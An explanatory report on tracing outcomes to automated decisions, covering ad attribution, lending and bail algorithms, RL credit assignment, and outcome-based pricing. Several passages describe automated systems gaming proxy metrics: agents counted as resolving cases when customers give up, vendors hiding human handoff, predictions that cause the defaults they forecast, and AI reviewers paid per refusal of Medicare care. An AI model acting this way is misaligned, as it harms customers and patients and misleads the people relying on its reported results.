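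The finding depends on the company's metrics. At Zalando, proxies that were closely correlated with the north star metric across customers also tended to track it across experiments. Clickbait would produce the opposite pattern. Enthusiastic users would click more and stay longer, but changes that raised clicks would drive people away. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60.2%, lower than all but one of the corrected methods.

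A company can check which case it is in by measuring each experiment's effect on a proxy in a random half of the customers and its effect on the north star in the other half, so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both measurements. At Zalando, ranking the proxies by how well the two halves agreed gave an order similar to ranking them by shared error, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

The company should still use one set of customers to choose a version and another to measure how well it did, as Chou and colleagues recommend. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the apparent reward from the uncorrected ranking more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562, even though the proxies and the resulting launches hadn't changed.

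## How can an outcome be traced to the decision that caused it?

Some of the customers who buy after getting the online shop's discount email would have bought without it. The incremental effect of a decision is the difference it makes to the outcome, like the benefit of job training. If customers with characteristics $x$ buy $Y(1)$ with the message and would buy $Y(0)$ without it, the average incremental effect on them is

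$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid x]$$

The shop can never observe both values for the same person, so it has to compare groups. Suppose rule A sends the message to 1,000 people who have just filled a basket, and rule B sends it to 1,000 people who haven't visited for months.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought after the message | 60 | 30 |
| Customers who would have bought anyway | 50 | 5 |
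| Extra buyers because of the message | 10 | 25 |

Rule A gets twice as many purchases in total, but rule B brings in two and a half times as many extra buyers. If an order earns the shop \$20 and the discount takes off \$5, rule A loses money, because its ten extra orders bring in \$200 and the discounts on all 60 orders cost \$300. Rule B brings in \$500 and costs \$150.

A system trained on purchases that follow its messages will learn rule A. The purchase rate in its training data is $b(x) + \tau(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the rate at which customers would have bought without a message. Here $b$ differs by 4.5 percentage points between the two groups and $\tau$ by only 1.5, so the ranking mostly reflects $b$. The system can keep raising its score by better identifying people who are about to buy, without changing anyone's mind. This gaming is easy to miss because every sale is real and no customer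 complains.

Random assignment removes the reward for finding people who would have bought anyway. Suppose the shop sends the message to a random half of each group. It scores each buyer who got the message as +2, each buyer who didn't as −2, and everyone else as 0. In rule A's group, about 30 of the 500 messaged customers buy and 25 of the other 500, so the total is $60 - 50 = 10$, the number of extra buyers from messaging the whole group. People who would have bought anyway add nothing to the score on average, because each is equally likely to count as +2 or −2. However, the score is much noisier than raw purchases, so a system needs data from far more customers to learn from it.

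### What eBay's adverts were worth

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), a study by economists working with eBay, found a large gap between the raw and incremental results of eBay's search adverts. In March 2012 the company stopped advertising on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the word "eBay", and unpaid links to eBay immediately picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks. People who search for a shop by name usually already plan to visit it, so eBay had been paying for clicks that it would mostly have received anyway.

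For other searches, eBay switched off its Google adverts in randomly chosen regions of the United States. An ordinary statistical analysis of sales and advertising records, with controls for region and time, had estimated the return on this spending at over 1,600%. The experiment estimated it at −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The records were misleading because people search more when they want to buy more, which raises both sales and advertising spending.

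The adverts did bring in new and infrequent eBay customers, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, who would have bought just as much without them. The result may not apply to a little-known shop, since fewer of its customers would have come anyway.

### Can good records replace an experiment?

Running an experiment means withholding adverts from people who might have responded to them, so advertisers often try to use statistics instead to correct for differences between customers. Automated targeting makes this hard because it is designed to show adverts to the people most likely to respond, so the people who see an advert differ from those who don't before the advert has had any effect (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*).

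Facebook's own experiments give a standard for judging the statistical corrections. Facebook randomly assigns users to a test group or a control group. When the advertiser's advert would have won the auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up instead, so the control group sees what it would have seen without the campaign. Some people in the test group never see the advert, so an analyst divides the difference in purchase rates between the groups by the share of the test group that saw it. If 1.2% of the test group buys against 0.8% of the control group, and only half the test group saw the advert, the advert raised the purchase rate among those who saw it by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ percentage points.

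Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) found that in half of 15 such experiments, the non-experimental methods misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared two non-experimental methods using 663 experiments and over 5,000 facts about each user. Propensity score matching compares people who saw the advert with people who were equally likely to see it but didn't. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the advert and who buys, then estimates the advert's effect from what the predictions leave unexplained.

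| Result measured | Median increase in the experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still estimated almost five times the true effect on late steps such as purchases. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the methods. Facebook used billions of small auctions to decide who saw an advert, and it didn't keep the details of each one. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. That fits the shop example, where rule A's customers were the most likely to buy without a message.

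An outside shop has far less information about Facebook's users than these researchers did. It is in a better position with its own emails, because it knows exactly which facts its system used to choose the recipients. But if the system always emails people with full baskets, the shop has no similar customers who weren't emailed to compare them with, however complete its records are.

### Last-click credit

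Most advertisers need to divide credit for sales among their adverts every day, and the simplest method is to use the last click. When a customer buys, the advert they clicked most recently gets all the credit, provided the click fell within a set period such as seven days. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) notes that this method can credit adverts for sales to people who would have bought anyway, and can miss adverts that worked without a click or outside the period.

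Suppose a video convinces someone on Monday that they need a new kettle. On Friday they search for the shop by name and click the advert at the top of the results. The search advert gets full credit for the sale. A system that moves money towards the adverts credited with sales will cut the videos and buy more adverts on the shop's name, as eBay did. Fewer people will then want kettles, yet credited sales per dollar may look excellent for months.

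An advertising company that is paid for the last click before a purchase can profit by appearing just before purchases that were going to happen anyway. It can do this legally by showing customers adverts on other websites for items already in their baskets. In a fraudulent method called cookie stuffing, a website owner who earns commission on referrals secretly loads the shop's tracking link on visitors' computers, and the shop then pays commission on anything those visitors happen to buy. Two of eBay's largest referral partners pleaded guilty to wire fraud over such schemes.

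Google's *About attribution models* lists only two ways of assigning credit that its advertising service still supports. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the last advert clicked, while data-driven attribution splits it between several adverts according to patterns in the data. Google says the choice affects how automated bids are optimised as well as what is reported.

### Buying incremental sales

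Since 2025, large platforms have begun letting advertisers aim directly for incremental sales. Meta introduced an incremental option in spring 2025, according to Loomer's *Incremental Attribution Explained* (2025). Meta's standard setting credits an advert with purchases made within seven days of a click or one day of a view. According to Meta's documentation, quoted in Social Media Today, the attribution setting affects both the delivery of adverts and the credit they get.

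Advertisers can switch on the option without withholding adverts from anyone. The system estimates which sales a new campaign caused. Meta trained it on thousands of past campaigns, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*. In Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance*, Meta claims an average improvement of about 20% for advertisers who tested the option. Google has instead made real experiments easier to run. *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster* (2025), a trade-press article, reports that lower costs bring these tests within reach of smaller advertisers.

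Gordon and colleagues (2023) show how a prediction like Meta's can work, and they say that Meta independently developed a similar approach. Each past experiment is one training example, and the model learns to predict the incremental effect that the experiment measured. The inputs are the campaign's budget, its industry, the number of people who clicked, and the number of purchases that would be credited to it under the last-click rule. Last-click purchases are a biased measure of the incremental effect, but they can still help predict it because campaigns with more of them may tend to have larger real effects.

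The model was trained on 2,226 Meta experiments. On campaigns it hadn't seen, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental sales per dollar, while last-click credit explained 19%. The gap was smaller for decisions about whether to keep or drop a campaign. A manager using last-click credit would have made a different decision from one based on the experiment in 12% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for a manager using the model.

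The model's accuracy depends on having many experiments that resemble the new campaign. With only 50 to learn from, it explained 37% of the variation. It explained 72% for advertisers missing from the training data, and its accuracy fell by over 20 percentage points when the training data left out the year or the travel companies it had to predict for. The study tested how well the model predicts, which is easier than staying accurate while an advertising system searches for people who raise the prediction. A shop that uses Meta's switch relies on Meta, which sells the adverts, to estimate their value, so it should occasionally run a real experiment to check.

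### Customers at risk and customers who respond

Subscription companies often predict which customers are likely to leave and offer them something to stay. This repeats the shop's mistake, since the risk of leaving is only $b(x)$ for a different outcome. Someone who is moving abroad is very likely to leave and won't change their plans for a gift.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) compared this practice with targeting the customers whose risk of leaving would fall most if they received an offer. It used two field experiments, which are summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit. Because each company made its offer to a random sample, Ascarza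 could estimate who responded and, from that, what different ways of choosing customers would have achieved.

Targeting customers by their likely response, rather than by their risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased the number who left. One plausible reason is that a renewal offer reminds people of a subscription they had forgotten to cancel.

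The customers who respond most to an offer may not be the most valuable to keep. An offer that makes a \$10 customer 30 percentage points more likely to stay is worth \$3, while one that makes a \$200 customer 5 points more likely to stay is worth \$10. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the extra profit an offer brings after its cost. In two further field experiments, campaigns based on that ranking were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

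### Outcomes that nobody sees

A shop can observe what customers do when it doesn't send them a message, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have an observed outcome.

Selective approval can make a lender's data misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose loan officers approved people with low incomes only when an interview reassured them, and nobody recorded the interviews. The low earners who received loans will have repaid well. A system trained on those records may treat low income as a sign of low risk and approve thousands of people whom an officer would have refused.

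Bail decisions also hide some outcomes, because a jailed defendant can't miss a court date. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, mainly according to the chance that they won't come back to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this chance, using defendants whom judges had released. The algorithm might release people whom judges had jailed, so the records couldn't directly show how its choices would have turned out.

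Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, but differences between judges still make it possible to test an algorithm that decides whom to jail. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 15 of them fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, and 12 fail to return. The algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If six of those ten were among the 15 who failed to return, nine failures remain among 80 released defendants, fewer than the strict judge's 12. This calculation needs no guesses, because all 90 outcomes are on record. The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, and it can only test rules stricter than the lenient judge's.

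Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. Both estimates involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants who had been released. The comparison between judges supports the claim that the algorithm ranks people better, but it can't confirm the exact percentages.

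A lender can estimate how often the applicants it refuses would default by approving a few of them at random. Suppose it would normally refuse 10,000 people a year, but lends \$1,000 to a random 2% of them. If 40 of the 200 default and cost \$700 each, while the other 160 earn \$100 each, the lender loses \$12,000. It learns that about 20% of the people it would normally refuse would default, give or take 3 percentage points. When it trains its system, it counts each of the 200 as fifty people, because each represents fifty from the original 10,000. It could lose less by making most of the random approvals just below its cut-off, but it would then learn less about everyone else. Courts have much stronger reasons to avoid releasing people at random than lenders have to avoid making random loans.

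The cheapest remedy is to infer how refused applicants would have repaid from the outcomes of applicants who got loans and had similar applications. Lenders sometimes assume that the refused applicants are more likely to default, for example one and a half times as likely. A lender can't test that figure with its own records. Records from other lenders that approved the same people can help, though those lenders may have approved them because they had more information.

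Automation makes it harder to trace outcomes to decisions. When fifty loan officers disagree about borderline cases, some borderline applicants get loans and their repayment can be observed. A single program that applies the same cut-off everywhere removes this variation, so its owner has to add randomness deliberately to restore it.

### Decisions that change what they predict

A lender that rates an applicant as risky may charge them more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative, in a paper titled *Performative Prediction*. They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once someone puts a model with settings $\theta$ into use. The model's average error is then

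$$E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one case $z$. Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the cases.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the basic interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the true risk because the lender charges more interest. The lender first predicts 6%, and 8.4% default. It retrains and predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. After several rounds, the prediction settles at 10%, which matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable when retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, the predictions would keep climbing if each point of predicted risk added more than one point of true risk.

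A model that predicts a 10% default rate looks accurate if 10% of borrowers default, but the records don't show that the lender's interest rates cause four of every ten defaults. To find out, the lender would have to charge randomly chosen rates to borrowers with the same prediction.

Scoring such a system on accuracy can also reward it for changing people. Under the squared penalty from the forecasting experiments, $(p-y)^2$, predicting 10% gives an average penalty of 0.09 per borrower. Predicting 0% gives only 0.06, because everyone gets the basic rate and fewer default. A false forecast therefore scores better here, although an honest one scored best for elections that the forecaster couldn't influence. The borrowers benefit in this case, but a system could also score well by making defaults almost certain, since that would make them easy to predict too.

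Customers can also influence one another, which undermines the comparison between randomly chosen groups. Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 6,000 customers of a mobile phone company. The contacts of customers in the campaign also used their phones more and became less likely to leave, even though the company had offered them nothing. If the shop's message raises a customer's spending by \$2 and also raises spending by friends in the comparison group by 50 cents, the groups differ by only \$1.50.

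The bias can go in the opposite direction when customers compete for limited stock. Suppose the shop has 100 kettles that would all sell without a discount. Customers with a discount buy 70 of them, leaving 30 for the others. The test shows 40 extra sales from the discount, but the shop has sold no more kettles than it would have without it. Assigning the discount by town instead of by individual reduces both problems, provided that customers mostly affect others in their own town and each town has its own stock. However, the shop then has far fewer independent units to compare.

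### Credit within one long task

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as searching files, writing code and running tests, before anyone scores the result. The incremental effect of a single step is the difference between the final score to expect after taking it and the score to expect from the same point if the agent acts as it usually does. Researchers write this as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

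where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the step, $Q$ the expected score after that step and $V$ the expected score before it. They call $A$ the advantage.

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation, doesn't try to estimate it step by step. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In its basic form, the model attempts the same task several times, and every step in attempt $i$ gets the same credit,

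$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's final score. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Every step in a successful attempt gets +1.73 and every step in a failed one gets −0.58. An agent that spends forty steps on a dead end before solving the problem has the dead end reinforced as strongly as the solution.

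Comparing attempts at the same task stops the model from getting credit for an easy task, much as a control group stops the shop's system from getting credit for eager customers. Training can still work because dead ends are more common in failed attempts, so they receive negative credit on average. This average only becomes clear over many attempts, and the comparison will never identify a useless but harmless habit that appears equally often in successful and failed attempts.

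An older approach trains a second network, the critic, to estimate $V$ at every point. If the estimated chance of success drops from 60% to 10% when the agent deletes a file, that step gets −0.5. The changes across all the steps add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so the critic divides the outcome among the steps without adding to it. But the critic's estimates may be wrong. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) found that critics in mathematical reasoning barely beat chance at identifying the best of several possible steps.

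They replaced the critic with fresh attempts from intermediate points. If six of ten attempts succeed when started just before a step, but only one of ten succeeds when started just after it, the step probably did harm. This measures the advantage directly, and models trained with it solved more mathematics problems than those trained with a critic. But making ten attempts from each of 200 points adds 2,000 partial runs for a single task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) gets part of the benefit with less computation by finding situations that occur in several attempts, such as the same web page, and comparing the steps the agent took from there. This helped agents in simulated households and an online shop, where situations often repeat. It helps less in a long programming task, where two attempts soon have different files.

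Asking a person to read the log and name the decisive step can be unreliable. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided their aircraft between the two during games that lasted up to seven minutes. After a bad result, they often misidentified the decisions that had caused it, tended to blame one of the advisers, and changed parts of their strategy that had little to do with the loss. The sample was small, and expert reviewers with a full log and no time pressure might do better, but a reviewer who sees only one run has no other run to check a guess against.

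Fresh attempts also require a task that you can restart from the middle. A programmer can restore a folder of code to its state at step 90, but a shop can't return a customer to the point before they read its twentieth message. Instead, the shop can have its system choose at random between offering a discount and asking another question at the twentieth message. The difference in average profit between the two groups of conversations is then the incremental effect of that choice, given how the system handles the rest of the conversation.

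## How do businesses steer automated decisions by outcomes?

An online shop that can tell which sales its messages caused still has to choose which measures to use for training its system, which for deciding what to launch, and which only for reporting the year's results to its directors. Large companies usually use a different measure for each purpose.

### The usual arrangement

At the top is a north-star metric, such as yearly profit per customer. Platforms typically check such long-run results every quarter or every year, according to the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, but their experiments last between three days and three months. The shop might therefore work like this:

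1. The directors choose yearly profit per customer as the north star and review it every quarter.
2. Each night, the system trains on purchases made within a week, minus returns so far.
3. Each new version goes through a two-week A/B test, and the shop compares the versions on one agreed score.
4. The shop also checks guardrail metrics, such as complaints and unsubscriptions. If one gets worse, the shop doesn't launch the version, even if purchases rose.
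5. A random 5% of customers stay on the old system for a year. Comparing them with everyone else shows the total effect of the year's launches.

Managers still make the final decision and weigh costs the experiment didn't measure. The workshop's participants preferred simple measures because people stop trusting a score when nobody can explain why it changed.

A guardrail can miss small harms. Say 1% of customers normally unsubscribe within two weeks, and a new message raises this to 1.05%. With 100,000 customers per group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 percentage points. If the shop blocks only versions that significantly raise unsubscriptions, it will miss this one four times in five. Ten such launches would raise the rate from 1% to 1.5%.

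The shop could instead launch a version only if the test rules out a rise of more than 0.1 percentage points. This rule would stop the harmful message four times in five, but it would also block 39% of messages that have no effect on unsubscriptions. Comparison with the customers on the old system is a better check on small harms that add up. With 50,000 such customers, a rise of half a percentage point would be about ten times the standard error.

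A long comparison also includes people a short test misses. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments contain too many highly active users, and someone who visits the shop every two months may never appear in a two-week test.

### Bing's faulty search results

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a fault gave some users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Two of the executives' main long-term goals were Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the fault looked like a success. People were searching again because their first attempt had failed, and clicking on adverts because the ordinary results were worse.

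Kohavi and colleagues worked out what Bing should measure by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment can't measure a change in the number of users, because its design fixes how many are in each group. Bing wants sessions per user to rise, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually fall, because people who find an answer quickly need fewer queries, but the number also falls when people give up.

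If users average 10 visits a month and 2 queries per visit, they each make 20 queries a month. Worse search results might cut visits to 9.6 but raise queries per visit to 2.3. Total queries would then rise by 10%, to about 22, even though users were already starting to leave.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the score for its experiments. Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising revenue only in ways that don't reduce such measures of engagement, which makes sessions per user a guardrail for revenue. One drawback is that, for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer didn't make the estimated effect more precise. Bing also had to assume that a better experience would eventually attract more users.

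Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up adverts. Linden (2012), who worked there, recalls that the adverts won A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. Amazon kept them for months before it could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and its own revenue.

### Amazon's preference for inputs

Amazon's managers have long preferred to set goals for things they control. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, wrote in his 2009 shareholder letter that senior leaders spent little time discussing financial results. The company had 452 detailed goals for the next year, of which 360 directly affected customers. The word "revenue" appeared eight times in those goals, and "net income" did not appear at all.

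Bezos argued that working on controllable inputs was the best way to improve financial results over time. A manager can lower a price, stock more products or speed up a delivery, and check within days whether the change happened. Profit responds more slowly and is noisier, so a manager judged only on profit may learn very little about which of their decisions helped.

In this report's terms, an input is a proxy, and people can game it. Former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr describe an example in *Working Backwards* (2021). Amazon wanted a wider selection and first counted new product pages, so teams added pages for products that few people wanted. It then counted how often customers viewed the pages, and later measured the share of those views where the product was in stock. Finally, it measured the share where the product was in stock and ready for fast delivery.

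Amazon could revise the measure because people had time to see what was going wrong. An automated system could create a million useless product pages before the next meeting. Input measures are therefore better suited to managing people, or to instructions that leave software no discretion, than to training a system that can choose how to raise them.

### Adverts that bid and write themselves

Advertisers already let software decide how much to pay for each advert. Google's automated bidding, for example, estimates how likely a click is to produce a sale and how much that sale is worth. The advertiser supplies the results through code on its website or by uploading them later. A simplified version of the rule is

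$$\text{bid} = \frac{p\,v}{R}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a click leads to a sale, $v$ is the value the advertiser reports for the sale, and $R$ is the revenue it wants for each dollar of advertising. If 2% of clicks lead to a \$50 order and the shop wants \$4 of revenue per dollar, the software bids 25 cents.

The advertiser decides what counts as success, and a poor choice can waste money. If the shop reports revenue, the software ranks a \$100 order with \$5 of profit above a \$60 order with \$20 of profit. A builder who reports completed enquiry forms has a worse problem, because automated programs can fill them in. Suppose 4% of visitors from one website send the form and a quarter of those become customers, while on another website programs send the form on 8% of visits and nobody becomes a customer. The software will bid twice as much for visitors from the second website. Reporting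 signed contracts would fix this, but they arrive weeks later and are much rarer. Even then, the advertiser may be paying for customers who would have come anyway.

Meta's Text Generation tool also uses a trained model to suggest variations on an advertiser's text. The first version imitated selected examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement called AdLlama, which Meta trained on how often people had clicked on past adverts.

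They used adverts that companies had run with several texts but the same image, title and targeting settings. For each pair of texts, the one with more clicks per view counted as better. From these pairs, they trained a reward model $r$ to score new texts, and then trained AdLlama to maximise

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the original text and $y$ the new one. The KL term measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the imitation model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it limits how hard training can push towards a high score. Jiang and colleagues added the last term because the model tended to write adverts that were too long. Unlike Cursor's models, which learn from users' reactions within hours, AdLlama learned from old records.

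For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. The AdLlama group's adverts had a 6.7% higher click-through rate ($p = 0.03$), and those advertisers created 18.5% more variations. Because Meta assigned advertisers at random, this is decent evidence that AdLlama made adverts more attractive to click on.

Jiang and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. They acknowledge in a footnote that they use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to use. Extra clicks could come from curious people who never buy, and an advertiser who pays per click would then lose money. Advertisers choose which texts to use, and this should stop the most embarrassing ones, but they choose before they know how much each one will sell.

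### YouTube's changing signals

YouTube has changed its recommendation signals several times because the earlier ones rewarded the wrong videos. Ranking by clicks favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails, so in 2012 YouTube began to emphasise watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% immediately after the change. The company accepted the loss because it thought watch time better reflected what viewers valued.

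Three Google researchers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained in 2016 how a ranking model could learn this. They gave each click a weight equal to the time the person then watched, and each recommendation that nobody clicked a weight of one. If a video appears $N$ times and gets $k$ clicks with watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the model learns a score close to

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N - k}$$

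Suppose YouTube recommends each of two videos 1,000 times and scores each by dividing the total minutes watched by the number of recommendations not clicked. The first gets 100 clicks, but people leave after a minute, so its score is $100/900 \approx 0.11$. The second gets 40 clicks and people stay for eight minutes, so its score is $320/960 \approx 0.33$. The second video therefore ranks higher on watch time, even though the first got more clicks.

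Creators can also game watch time, for example by stretching a three-minute answer to ten minutes, and people sometimes keep watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as valued watch time. Most viewers never see or answer a survey, so a model predicts how they would have responded. Predicted ratings are easier to game than real ones, because a recommendation system can find videos whose ratings the model overestimates.

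Retention is closer to YouTube's long-run interest but slower to measure. In one test listed by Sigerson and colleagues, a more varied home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day. The effect was still growing after four months, so a test lasting only a few weeks would have underestimated it.

### Paying for resolved customer-service cases

Companies that sell customer-service software increasingly charge by result. In their 2025 terms, the definition of a result varies widely from company to company, though prices in this market change often.

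| Company | What it charged for in 2025 | Does silence count as success? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | \$0.99 for each resolution | Yes, if the customer leaves without asking for more help after the last answer |
| Zendesk | \$1.50 for each automated resolution bought in advance, or \$2 otherwise | Yes, after 72 hours without activity, if a language model also judges the case resolved |
| Sierra | A negotiated price for an agreed result, such as a resolved case or a prevented cancellation | It depends on the contract |
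| Salesforce | \$2 for each conversation, or \$0.10 for each action under a later plan | Not relevant, because it charged for use |

Silence is an ambiguous signal because satisfied customers and customers who have given up both stop writing. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations, solves 500 problems and drives away 150 people who never ask for a human. If those 150 are counted as resolved, the shop pays about \$644 for 650 resolutions at \$0.99 each, or \$1.29 for each problem solved. If 100 of the 150 then phone the shop, at \$6 a call, the false resolutions cost it another \$600.

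A vendor that earns nothing when its agent hands a conversation to a person has a reason to make the agent persist, or to make the option to ask for a person harder to find. The risk of losing the contract discourages this, but only if the shop can tell whether customers stopped replying because their problem was solved or because they gave up.

Intercom and Zendesk count resolutions with their own software. A business that wants to dispute the bill needs separate evidence, such as later complaints or a survey of randomly chosen customers who stopped replying. Paying per conversation, as Salesforce's customers could, avoids arguments about what counts as resolved, but the vendor earns the same when the agent fails.

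### WISeR pays companies for refusing care

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started two programmes in 2026 that pay companies by results. In one, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), six technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatment in six states. The programme covers just over a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

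Some of this spending looks wasteful. Medicare's average payment for skin substitutes rose from about \$2,300 per service in 2019 to \$21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health-policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company that refuses a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules can earn a share of what Medicare would have spent on it, but it earns nothing for an approval. Health economists writing in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* expect the programme to reduce spending but call for close monitoring, because companies earn more when they refuse more.

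CMS has several safeguards against wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must review each refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for every further review but can earn only one payment per patient for each service. It loses that payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to companies that are inaccurate or slow.

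These rules reduce the reward for a wrong refusal but may not remove it. Let $P$ be the payment for a refusal, $a$ the chance that someone gets a wrong refusal reversed, and $c$ the extra cost of dealing with the reversal. Leaving audits aside, a wrong refusal still pays if

$$(1-a)P - ac > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad a < \frac{P}{P+c}$$

If a payment is \$100 and each reversal adds \$30 in costs, the company profits from wrong refusals unless doctors and patients get more than 77% of them reversed. Many patients will give up before they get a reversal, especially if they are ill. Audits are therefore very important, because a lower quality score reduces the company's earnings on all its refusals, including the correct ones.

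The clinician's review may also be weaker than it sounds. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* quotes critics who say that busy clinicians often defer to the software's suggestion. In the programme's first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems, including delays and technical failures, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for.

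Some of these problems affected patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that one Oklahoma farmer spent about ten hours on the road to get a single injection. The director of the CMS centre that runs WISeR told the reporters that it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* repeats a Washington Post figure for Texas, where federal and company officials estimated that companies approved only 62% of requests at the first attempt. The newsletter opposes the programme, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the other 38% were unnecessary, badly documented or wrongly refused.

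The best early evidence compares the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, use of the targeted steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

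WISeR's payments are based on avoided spending, not on what happens to patients afterwards. They also leave out the most useful kind of saving, which comes from teaching doctors the coverage rules so that they stop sending unnecessary requests. That saves Medicare money but leaves the company with fewer requests to refuse. CMS can penalise companies that neglect this teaching, but it doesn't pay them for the requests this prevents.

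### ACCESS pays for improved health

The second programme, Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS), pays organisations to manage long-term illnesses such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. It pays for results, so organisations can choose their methods, including apps, home monitors, video appointments and ordinary visits. *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025), written by two CMS officials, argues that paying for specific activities limits innovation and can raise costs.

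CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a maximum of \$360 for a patient's first year in the early heart, kidney and metabolic programme, which covers high blood pressure. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the rest, though an organisation may waive the patient's share. Medicare pays half of its share during the year and withholds the other half. An organisation with 1,000 such patients would receive up to \$144,000 in monthly payments and have the same amount at stake at the end of the year.

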